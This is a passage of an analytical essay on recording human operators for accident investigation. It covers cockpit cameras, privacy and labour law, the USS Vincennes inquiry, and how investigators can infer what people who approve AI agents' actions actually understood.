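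Investigators reply that the law already protects these recordings. In the United States, the NTSB may not publish cockpit audio or video. It can publish transcripts and relevant still images, but must first hide anything in an image that readily identifies a person. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada points out that Canadian law and ICAO's rules now protect images too. A 2024 US law also forbids the FAA and airlines from using cockpit voice recordings to discipline a crew.

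These protections all have exceptions. The 2024 law allows the use of voice recordings in criminal investigations. Under ICAO and EU rules, an authority can release a recording if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. No one can therefore assure pilots that prosecutors will never use the footage. Pilots also distrust the promise of confidentiality. Flight International reported an early ALPA objection that nobody could keep the images from the media, and the committee notes that voice recordings have since leaked.

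It is also unclear which recordings the rules cover. In 2018 an Air Niugini Boeing 737 came down in a lagoon short of the runway at Chuuk, in Micronesia. An engineer in the cockpit had filmed the approach on his phone. The video helped investigators, but both pilots were identifiable in the version the investigating authority released. IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023) explains that most countries protect only recordings from installed equipment. The federation wants ICAO to protect any recording of a cockpit or the people in it, whatever device made it.

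The same gap could exist in an office. A company might promise never to use its safety log for discipline but make no such promise about its meeting software's transcript of the same conversation.

### Whether pictures mislead

ALPA's third argument is that investigators may misinterpret images and reach the wrong conclusion. The British researchers found that pictures are so compelling that an investigator may misread one without realizing it. Many cockpit switches are also unlit, so a camera may not show their positions at night.

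A few ballooning instructors had filmed training flights with several small cameras. Their federation said the recordings showed what a pilot did but not why, because they left out the changes in wind and weather the pilot was responding to.

But flight data can also be misleading. On an Indonesian MD-83 whose operator had chosen to fit a cockpit camera, an engine exceeded its limits during a flight. The flight data recorder showed that the automatic throttle had switched off at about that time, so investigators considered whether the aircraft had malfunctioned. The video showed that the crew had caused both events by pushing the thrust levers forward just beforehand.

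The committee recommends that only specially trained investigators interpret images, and that they check the images against other evidence. These are sensible conditions for using a camera, but they do not show that investigators would be better off without one.

### Spending the money on better data

The fourth argument is that cameras may have some value but other equipment has more. The committee supports an interface record like the one in ICAO's standard "in lieu of" cameras. For new aircraft types, it also supports storing more flight data, such as what pilots enter into the flight management system.

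Atlas Air flight 3591 crashed in Texas in 2019 after somebody activated the autopilot's go-around mode, apparently by accident. The flight data recorder stored the mode but not the press of the button that activated it. The NTSB concluded that cockpit images could have confirmed what happened. A sensor on the button would also have confirmed the press, but not shown how someone came to press it.

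Lau answered that the better data mostly does not exist yet. He wrote that aircraft rarely record entries in the flight management computer, or modes that a pilot has armed but are not yet active. A camera could capture these on today's aircraft, while the interface standard applies only to new designs.

There is little statistical evidence on either side. When EASA considered requiring sound recording on light aircraft, British accident investigators argued that it would help explain accidents. EASA compared medical helicopters heavy enough to need a voice recorder with lighter ones that did not. It found stable safety trends since 2005 and no evidence that the recorders had made flights safer, so it recommended sound recording instead of requiring it. The comparison is not a very good test, though, because what investigators learn from one helicopter's recording can lead to repairs or training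 that also protect helicopters without a recorder.

### How far the pilots have prevailed

So far, regulators have mostly sided with the pilots on cameras. In November 2010 ICAO's Air Navigation Commission deferred a proposal on image recorders until a task force had studied how to protect safety information. The task force's work strengthened the guidance on protection, but the 2018 standard still left cameras optional because of privacy concerns.

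Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, initially sided with the investigators and agreed in 2003 to require cameras in commercial airliners, but by 2012 it was waiting for ICAO. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada closed its recommendation for cameras in March 2026, citing the recommendation's age and Transport Canada's refusal to act without an international agreement, as well as the low remaining risk. The closure is therefore better evidence that the pilots had influence than that their arguments were strong.

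In the United States, the advisory committee became less willing during 2025 to support requiring cameras. In January, the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Interim Report* (2025) described cameras as useful alongside other evidence. The committee was drafting conditions that the FAA should meet before requiring them, including laws to keep the images out of criminal and disciplinary cases. By August it had decided not to support any requirement for airliners. Of the 14 voting members, none of which was an accident investigation agency, 11 agreed with the final report as written and three, including both pilots' organizations, agreed with comments or exceptions.

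The FAA said on 30 September 2026 that it was still reviewing these recommendations, according to The Straits Times' *Flydubai incident renews debate over cockpit video recorders*. The question had come up again after a flydubai pilot stabbed his colleague during a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv.

Pilots have had less success resisting audio recording. FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* reported that ALPA also had concerns about 25-hour voice recorders, but the FAA now requires them on newly built aircraft. Congress had ordered the longer recordings in the same 2024 law that restricts their use for discipline. Staff in other industries could similarly accept more recording in return for a legal limit on how their employer can use it.

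The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's report opposes cameras in airliners but recommends them for helicopters that fly charter passengers, many of which carry no other recorder. Among the benefits, it lists regular evaluation of crews and deterring rule-breaking, which are close to the uses airline pilots fear. In December 2025 the committee's *Report Addendum (Tasking 4.l)* (2025) proposed low-cost sound and image recorders for turbine helicopters with fewer than ten seats. ALPA and the Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations both voted for the proposal. Pilots seem to object less when investigators would otherwise have almost nothing to work from.

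### Operators in offices, hospitals and control rooms

The argument about discipline is stronger for people who supervise AI than for pilots. After an air accident, an independent safety agency takes the recorders. If the water company recorded its operator, the company would own the recording, run the first inquiry and decide whether to dismiss her. It would also have an interest in the outcome, because blaming a careless operator would cost it less than blaming a badly designed screen.

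How much privacy an operator would lose depends on where she works. Control rooms are the most like cockpits, because several people work there together. In a hospital, a microphone would also record patients, and copies of the screen would contain their medical records. Someone who approves an agent's actions from home would have a camera in her house. Her work is mostly reading and typing, so investigators would learn less from the camera than from one in a cockpit.

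The cost argument against recording operators is also stronger for AI agent products, because they often don't record the text of the request that a person approved. Without that text, a video of the person reading it would be hard to interpret.

Some objections remain even without a camera. An interface record shows how long each operator spent on each approval, and a manager could use it to rank staff by speed. Pilots' unions had a similar concern when they put text-message recorders on their list.

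But recording less does not always protect the operator, though the committee knows of companies that run aircraft and refuse to use their recording equipment because they fear liability. The least detailed log is the most damaging to the water company's operator, because it contains only her approval. If the screen never named the clinic, a copy of that screen would be her best defense.

### What European law allows

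The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A legal study for EASA, quoted in the US committee's report, concludes that even technical flight data can be personal if someone can combine it with other data to work out what a crew member did. A log entry such as "User 7, approved, 02:14:32" is therefore personal data if the company can look up who user 7 is.

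Under the GDPR, the company can keep that entry, but it needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose, must tell staff what it records, and may keep only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a suitable basis, because few employees can freely refuse their employer. If the purpose is to investigate accidents, the company cannot simply start using the record to rank its staff. Employees can also ask for a copy of their own data, which could help an operator who needs to defend herself.

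Continuous recording is harder to justify because almost none of it will ever help an investigation. The EASA study considered this problem for a system that would send and store data from every flight, and concluded that rare accidents could still justify the collection if the data were strongly encrypted and kept for a limited time. The same reasoning could support recording the water company's approval screens. It would be much harder to apply to a camera on the operator's face, which would capture more of her private behavior and reveal less about the decision.

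In December 2024, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined a real-estate company €40,000 for software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted periods without typing or mouse movement as inactivity. The company also filmed its staff constantly. The CNIL noted that an employee who was not typing might be in a meeting or on the telephone. A company that logs approval screens could defend the practice more easily if it saved a screen only when the operator had to make a decision, and never used the recorded times to measure effort.

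Works councils, which represent employees within a company, can add stricter limits. In Germany an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. An ordinary machine log with user names may be enough to require the council's agreement. In 2024 a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT, partly because the staff used private accounts that the employer could not see into. A company log of their prompts would have weakened that reasoning. An agreement with the council can also settle who may open a record and whether a manager may use it for discipline, which is much of what the pilots want.

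Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It also interpreted the exception narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not property, and general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify.

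| What a company might do | Does the emotion ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Save the approval screen and the operator's click | No |
| Film the operator without using AI to analyze her emotions | No, but the GDPR makes this hard to justify |
| Sound an alarm when she seems to be falling asleep | No, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| Use AI to detect frustration or anxiety in her face or voice | Yes, unless it is necessary for medical or safety reasons |
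| Use AI to detect frustration in the words she types | No, on the Commission's reading, because the words are not biometric data |

The water company might be able to argue that it needed the fourth item to protect patients, but the furniture shop could not, because it risked only its data. Confusion would be the most useful state to detect in an operator who is misreading a system, but the Act doesn't include it in its examples of emotions, so a company that tried to read it from her face would be taking a legal risk. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk even where the exception applies, and it also classes software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such software.

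In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to go further and propose a law on managing workers by algorithm, which would restrict the use of data about workers' emotional state and private communications.

American workers have much less protection. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives as it applied to married couples. The constitutional right to privacy it recognized limits governments, not private employers. The working paper attached to the US committee's report overstates the decision by claiming that it gave citizens a right to privacy in all their affairs, including at work. Some states have their own laws. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, telephone or internet use, but employers that have given notice can monitor them.

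## Whether a false belief can be reconstructed from records

Interface and operator records can explain a misreading only if investigators can infer from them what someone believed. The USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an airliner in 1988, is a hard test case. Investigators had detailed machine data and part of an interface record, and they began questioning the crew within three days.

### The crew of the Vincennes

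On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The crew mistook the Airbus A300 for an attacking F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after take-off, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, crew members had told him that the aircraft was descending.

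Aegis, the combat system on the USS Vincennes, stored its radar tracks on tape. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit. Crew members on a second US ship, the USS Sides, also saw it climb. Analysts could use the tapes to work out which buttons the console operators had pressed and what their readouts had displayed. But they could not do this for the captain, his main adviser on air defense or the tactical action officer, who were closest to the decision.

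The console record helped explain why the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer radio queries with a code. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The sailor in charge of identification reported a military Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes showed that he had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airport, because he had to change the range by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. The inquiry never identified such an aircraft, so this is an inference, but it accounts for both the code and why he attributed it to the airliner.

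Investigators could not explain the reports of a descent in the same way. Many came from the tactical information coordinator, who passed correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. He then began reporting that it was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. Three other crew members supported him, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently.

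The inquiry suggested two explanations, one based on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, gives a third.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator called out the distance, which others took for altitude, or he confused the two figures on his readout | The distance was falling as he made his reports | Why crew members also reported a speed well above the airliner's |
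| Under stress, he distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which the advisers called "scenario fulfillment" | He was certain that the aircraft was an F-14, and was reportedly yelling by the end | Why he made this particular mistake, since the theory would fit almost any false report of an attack |
| The captain asked about the airliner's old track number, which the computer had given to a US Navy jet that was descending | The crew reported a speed of about 445 knots, close to the jet's 448 and well above the airliner's 385 | Why the coordinator went on reporting a descent as he updated the airliner's distance |

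The inquiry's timeline partly supports Cox. It shows that about two minutes before the missiles hit, one console operator selected the old number for five seconds, and that the number then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. The inquiry did rule out a related fault, in which two aircraft share a number at the same time. More than one explanation could be true, because a crew already expecting an attack would be less likely to question a wrong number.

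A recording of the ship's internal voice circuits would probably have narrowed this down. It could have shown whether the coordinator used the word "altitude" and which track number the captain asked about. The inquiry relied on testimony and written logs for these conversations. Cox reports that a Navy camera team was aboard and that its footage shows confusion, cheering and shouting. The footage is evidence of the crew's mood, but the cheering doesn't establish what they believed about the aircraft's altitude.

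The importance of the false reports is also uncertain. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not settle the issue. The captain testified that it was one piece of information among many.

The inquiry could still recommend useful changes. It asked the Navy to find a way for the transponder equipment to follow the selected aircraft automatically, and it asked for an option to show altitude on the senior officers' large screens. Those screens could not display altitude in real time, so the officers had to look at a small readout or trust what they heard. Showing altitude on the large screens would make sense under any of the three explanations.

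### What four seconds can prove

The Vincennes investigators weighed their explanations in words. Expressing the same reasoning in probabilities can make it easier to check. Evidence supports one explanation over another to the extent that it would be more likely if the first were true than if the second were.

The furniture shop's operator approved the deletion of live orders four seconds after a 300-word summary appeared. Suppose an investigator starts by treating it as equally likely that she did not read the summary or that she read it and misunderstood it. Suppose also that the probability of an operator approving within four seconds is 0.6 if she does not read the summary and 0.02 if she does. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

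The first probability divided by the second is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. This is called the likelihood ratio, and it turns even odds into odds of 30 to 1:

Probability that she did not read = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 0.97

That looks close to certain, but it depends heavily on the assumptions.

| What the investigator assumes | Probability of approval within four seconds if she read | Resulting probability that she did not read |
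|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| She normally reads nine requests out of ten | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| "Read" means only that she read the first line | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| The summary was on her screen for a minute before the button appeared | 0.3 | 0.67 |

The third row matters most in the furniture shop case, because she had time to read the first line, which contained the misleading phrase "the archive copy". If the investigator counts that as reading, the timing is little help in deciding which explanation is right. The last row does not apply to her, because the summary and the button appeared together.

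A company can replace some of these guesses with measurements. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove careless responses from their online survey of software developers. Completion times seemed to fall into two groups, so they fitted two overlapping curves to 379 of the responses. A time of 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, and they excluded responses that took less than 13 minutes. The furniture shop could do the same with approval times for summaries of similar length. It would also have to ask a sample of operators what they had just approved, because fast approvals are not necessarily careless.

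### What her question adds

Even if the operator did not read the summary, the timing does not show whether she clicked out of habit or because she already believed db-7 was the test copy. Either would lead to a quick approval. If a four-second approval has a probability of 0.6 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the timing does not help the investigator choose between them.

The operator had earlier asked the agent whether db-7 was the test copy, which helps distinguish a false belief that it was from a click made out of habit. Suppose that 30% of operators who end up with that belief would have asked such a question beforehand, compared with 3% of those who click out of habit. Her question is then 10 times as likely if she held the belief. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the probability that she believed db-7 was the test copy rises from 0.5 to about 0.91.

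The question also gives the investigator a specific belief to test, which no measurement of time can do. The agent's ambiguous reply then becomes important evidence, because the belief would be much harder to explain if the agent had told her that customers were using db-7.

An investigator who does not know the operator's habits can misread both the timing and the question. If the operator asks about the test copy before every deletion, her question that afternoon is much weaker evidence. Investigators also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. A camera might show that she looked only at the Approve button, but an operator who clicks after four seconds has little time to look anywhere else. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for her gaze and her timing as if they were independent would exaggerate the case against her.

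### Looking, explaining and remembering

Gaze data can rule out understanding more reliably than it can prove it. An operator whose eyes never reached a line of text almost certainly did not read it, but one who looked straight at it may still have missed it. In an experiment published in 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The gorilla had nothing to do with their task, so an operator checking for a server's name would probably do better, but operators may most need to notice hazards that nobody expected.

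People who supervise AI agents can misread the evidence they see. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or subtly wrong. The study combined gaze, physiological signals, interaction logs and self-reports with task results. Participants who missed the subtle defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had such evidence but misinterpreted it. So if a log records that an operator ran a test before approving the work, the operator could have understood the problem or been falsely reassured by the result.

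Showing more of the agent's work does not necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that participants who saw a long list of a computer-use agent's steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects. Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners, some of whom skipped their agents' displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. One said that following it closely made him less "a user benefiting from AI" and "more of a maintainer of AI". Investigators should therefore be careful about treating an opened "Details" section as evidence that the operator read it.

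Hospitals have found that many written reasons are of little use, even though they seem like more direct evidence of what a person understood. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs and often asks for a reason when they override a warning. In 2007 Amy Grizzle and colleagues published a study of these reasons at several US Veterans Affairs medical centers. The software required a reason for the most serious warnings, yet about half of the entries gave none. The researchers rated only about a fifth as useful to somebody checking the order. When a doctor types just a full stop to close the box, the record doesn't show whether they had a good reason for the prescription or hadn't read the warning.

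The same could happen to the expectations that a console might require operators to state before a high-stakes action. If the furniture shop's console required one before every command, operators would soon learn the shortest text it accepts. Asking only before irreversible actions should produce better answers.

People's later accounts can also be wrong, even when they are sincere. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but sometimes they secretly swapped in the rejected one. Participants failed to notice most of the swaps and explained a choice they had not made.

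The US Department of Defense compared the Vincennes crew's memories with the tapes minute by minute. Several crew members remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet at about the time of the launch, when the airliner was close to 13,000 feet. One of them said of that figure, "I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The inquiry concluded that one sailor had remembered a real reading from that later moment.

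Some memories were accurate, such as the coordinator's recollection of the aircraft at 11,000 feet and 15 miles away, which matched the tapes. But agreement between witnesses was a poor guide to accuracy. Several crew members remembered the same incorrect transponder code, 6675 instead of 6760. They may have picked it up from one another, in which case their agreement would add little to a single account. Without the tapes, investigators might have concluded that the aircraft had descended, because so many people remembered it descending.

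An operator's account is still worth having, because only she can say what she thought "the archive copy" meant. Investigators should interview her early, before she learns how the accident happened, and compare her answers with the times and text in the log.

### Approvals and interruptions

Approvals are the most common record that operators of AI agents leave, and they may be the least informative. An approval is evidence that someone checked a request only if that person would have refused a bad one.

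Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

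Anthropic used these results to argue for a feature that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. They approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, not far below the 97% approval rate for all prompts in ordinary use, although the two figures come from different groups of people. Even with these caveats, an approval recorded beside a harmful command is very weak evidence of what the operator noticed.

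A refusal is much stronger evidence, and so is an approval of a type of request that people often refuse. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plans are probably rejected as a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that people think harder about plans. A company that wants its approval log to be better evidence of what operators understood could ask them to approve fewer, larger decisions, though they might then miss a wrong value in one of the commands.

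The decline over a session in the study suggests that repetition wears people down, which investigators could not see in a log of one person's approval. But the figures do not separate testers who never read the command from those who read it and thought it was harmless.

An operator's reputation for careful work, or her security training, is weak evidence that she read a particular request. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The survey relied on self-reports and does not establish why these patterns occur.

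Sometimes an operator can approve by doing nothing. In an experiment described in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched a recording of an agent working on websites designed to manipulate their users. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. A participant who watched closely and agreed would therefore leave the same record as one who had stopped watching.

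Interruptions are more informative because the operator has to act, but their frequency is easy to misinterpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's figures for Claude Code users. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. If so, a fall in manual approvals may reflect a different way of supervising rather than a loss of attention. The figures do not show how many problems these users missed.

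Users often disagree with a coding agent without interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with these agents, found that users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. But after roughly 46% of prompts, they pushed back once the agent had finished, usually by typing a correction. A correction such as "I meant the staging server" is valuable to an investigator because it records what the user had expected.

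### Dekker's objection

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that investigators can reach wrong conclusions even with excellent records. Because they know the outcome, they search a large amount of data for pieces that fit it. For example, they might treat one hurried remark and one skipped check, twenty minutes apart, as evidence that a crew was rushing. Dekker calls this cherry-picking. He also warns against comparing what people did with a single fact or rule that the investigator now knows was important.

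A larger record gives an investigator more pieces to choose from, which is a serious problem for every proposal to record more. An investigator with a year of an operator's chats could probably find one message that made her look careless and another that made her look confused.

Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge the same behavior. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney reported a study in which 112 anesthesiologists judged the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

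In his review of the Vincennes case, General Crist used the kind of reasoning Dekker objects to. He criticized the captain's air-defense adviser for passing on the false reports, because a "quick reference" to the adviser's own readout would have shown the altitude rising. That is true, but Crist already knew which of the readout's dozen or so items to look for. The adviser was relaying the surface and air situation by radio while the ship fought gunboats and turned so sharply that books and equipment fell from the desks. Dekker distinguishes between data that was available and data a person could realistically have observed, given their other tasks and the design of the display. Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

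Dekker proposes instead that investigators rebuild the situation in the order the person experienced it. They list the events with their times and divide them into episodes. For each episode, they establish what the person could have observed, and only then ask which goals, knowledge and focus of attention would have made the person's actions seem sensible at the time. At the furniture shop, they would start with the colleague's note that the cleanup was "tested, ready to run", and come to the four-second approval only after the agent's ambiguous reply.

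Reconstructing events from the operator's point of view makes it harder to judge her by facts she did not have. But the method assumes that her actions made sense to her, and a determined investigator can find a sympathetic explanation for almost anyone's actions. In the Tempe crash, for example, a reconstruction could explain why looking away from the road had come to feel safe, but investigators would still need the camera footage to establish that the operator had looked away.

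In its investigation of Air France flight 447, BEA tried to go further than a psychologically plausible explanation of what the crew did. Its human factors group, made up of three BEA investigators and four outside experts, two of them pilots, also asked whether another crew, other crews at the same airline, or crews in general would be likely to respond the same way. The answer affects the remedy, because a mistake that most crews would make suggests that the display, the training or the procedure is at fault, and there is little reason to redesign an aircraft over a mistake peculiar to one crew.

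Experts who know about the crash may still answer that question with hindsight. A company that runs AI agents can often test it. The furniture shop could show the original screen, with the same earlier conversation and a similar workload, to 20 operators who have not heard about the lost orders. Before the test, the investigators could write down what each explanation predicts. For instance, if operators approve mainly because the agent's reply is ambiguous, far fewer should approve when the reply is a clear no.

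Investigators could also compare that afternoon with uneventful ones. If the operator approves nearly every request in about four seconds, including requests she can later describe accurately, her speed on the day of the loss does not help explain it. If she usually takes a minute, they have reason to ask why this request seemed familiar.

If 15 of the 20 operators approve the deletion, the shop would have good reason to change the screen, although it still would not know what its own operator had believed. If only two approve, it would need to look more closely at what was different for her, starting with the handover note and what her colleague might have told her aloud.

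## Misuse, changed behaviour and cost

Pilots who oppose cockpit cameras expect that recordings made for safety will reach people who want them for other purposes. Two cases in 2026 tested that expectation. In India, investigators refused a request from a dead captain's father and a pilots' federation to give an outside committee access to a cockpit recording. In the United States, investigators accidentally published enough information for strangers to reconstruct a cockpit recording.

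### The Air India 171 recordings

The preliminary report on the Air India crash did not identify which pilot had asked the other about the fuel switches, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). Readers could therefore suspect either pilot, and nobody outside the inquiry could check those suspicions. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that investigators were increasingly considering deliberate action by a pilot, according to a later article in The Straits Times. The captain's father, Pushkaraj Sabharwal, alleged that officials who visited his home had implied that his son cut off the fuel.

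In October 2025, Sabharwal and the Federation of Indian Pilots petitioned India's Supreme Court for an independent committee under a retired judge to investigate the crash (Rai, 2026, *Why AAIB won't release AI171 cockpit recordings as probe nears end*). The petition also asked for the committee to receive the cockpit recording. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau refused in July 2026. Its affidavit, quoted in *SC Told* (Saxena, 2026), calls the rule against publishing cockpit audio and images "an absolute statutory prohibition". The bureau argued that witnesses who expect their statements to surface in court will become guarded or stop cooperating.

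That argument is strongest for interviews, because a witness can decide what to leave out. It is weaker for recordings of two pilots who have died, although future crews might say less if they expected outsiders to hear the recordings. The petitioners also asked for something narrower than publication. The Indian federation wanted someone independent to hear one recording because it distrusts the people who would otherwise interpret it. Pilots' unions in the United States share that distrust, but they want to keep recordings away from people who might misuse them.

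The bureau has prepared a transcript and carried out a "psychological autopsy", a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind, usually from interviews and personal records, according to CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). The court filing did not identify who was examined. Without a view of the cockpit, investigators may therefore look much further into a pilot's private life than a camera would have.

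The final report had not appeared by the start of December 2026. The government had promised to give the court a draft in a sealed cover in the first week of October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). On 18 November it asked the court for another two to three weeks. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that no date had been set. By then the federation was asking investigators to look at an electrical fire on the same aircraft in January 2022, though it did not claim that the fire had caused the crash.

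Confidentiality works badly when an organization releases only part of a record. Suppose the water company told a newspaper that its operator had approved the closure in nine seconds, but kept the approval screen confidential. She could not show that the screen never named the clinic. A company that promises confidentiality should let the operator, or someone acting for her, examine the whole record before citing any of it against her.

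### Rebuilding sound from a picture

UPS flight 2976 crashed after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing 15 people, including its three pilots. NTSB investigators heard a high-pitched ringing on the cockpit voice recording that they could not explain. They published spectrograms of it, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. US law forbids the agency from releasing cockpit audio, but spectrograms had seemed safe to publish.

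Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about spaceflight and aviation, suggested online that somebody could turn the pictures back into sound, and some of his followers did. *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, said it took him about ten minutes. He used an AI tool to write the code, and added that the AI relied on existing tools and that someone could have written the code by hand, but much more slowly.

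To make a spectrogram, software cuts a recording into short, overlapping slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. The resulting picture shows time along the bottom, frequency up the side, and strength as brightness. It leaves out each wave's phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle when the slice begins. A person cannot read words from the picture, and without the phases a computer cannot convert it directly to sound.

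But neighboring slices share much of the same sound, so most combinations of phases would make them contradict each other. A method that Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published in 1984 exploits this:

1. Take the strengths from the picture and guess the phases.
2. Convert the result to sound, averaging wherever the overlapping slices disagree.
3. Make a new spectrogram of that sound and keep its phases, but put back the strengths from the original picture.
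4. Repeat until the sound hardly changes.

The result is approximate, and a sharper picture improves it. The method is over forty years old, but AI has made the reconstruction quick for people without the relevant skills. If an agency judges a release by how much expertise an attacker would need, its judgement can easily be out of date.

The NTSB responded by closing public access to its files on thousands of investigations. In its notice *Docket Status*, the agency attributed the reconstructions to advances in image recognition and computing.

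People researching unrelated crashes lost access to the agency's files because of one set of pictures. By the end of May the agency had restored most of the files, but 41 were still under review.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called posts that used the audio "disgusting" and "manipulated". Manley thought the pilots sounded calmer than he had expected from the transcript. The original is secret, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell how faithful a reconstruction is. A pilot's family therefore could not rely on a flattering version or refute a damaging one.

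The NTSB had removed what a person could hear and left in much of what a computer could recover. A company that shares a redacted log of an AI system could make the same mistake in several ways:

- **Blurred text.** Software can blur thousands of candidate words in the same way and look for a match.
- **Hashes.** A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text. If the operator's answer was "yes" or "no", anyone can compute both codes and compare them.
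- **Embeddings.** These are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and companies use them to search their logs. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell recovered 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings.

Before a company releases anything derived from a confidential record, it should have someone try to recover the original with current tools. Even if the attempt fails, that result holds only for a limited time, because the company cannot take the file back when the tools improve.

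### What monitoring does to performance and stress

Leaks happen occasionally, but operators would work with the logging every day. Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly in jobs such as data entry and call handling. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 63 of these studies, with 70 independent samples. It reports each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 or −1 if the relationship is perfect.

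| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Monitoring has a real but small effect on stress. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. The effect also varies widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.18, so if they follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings.

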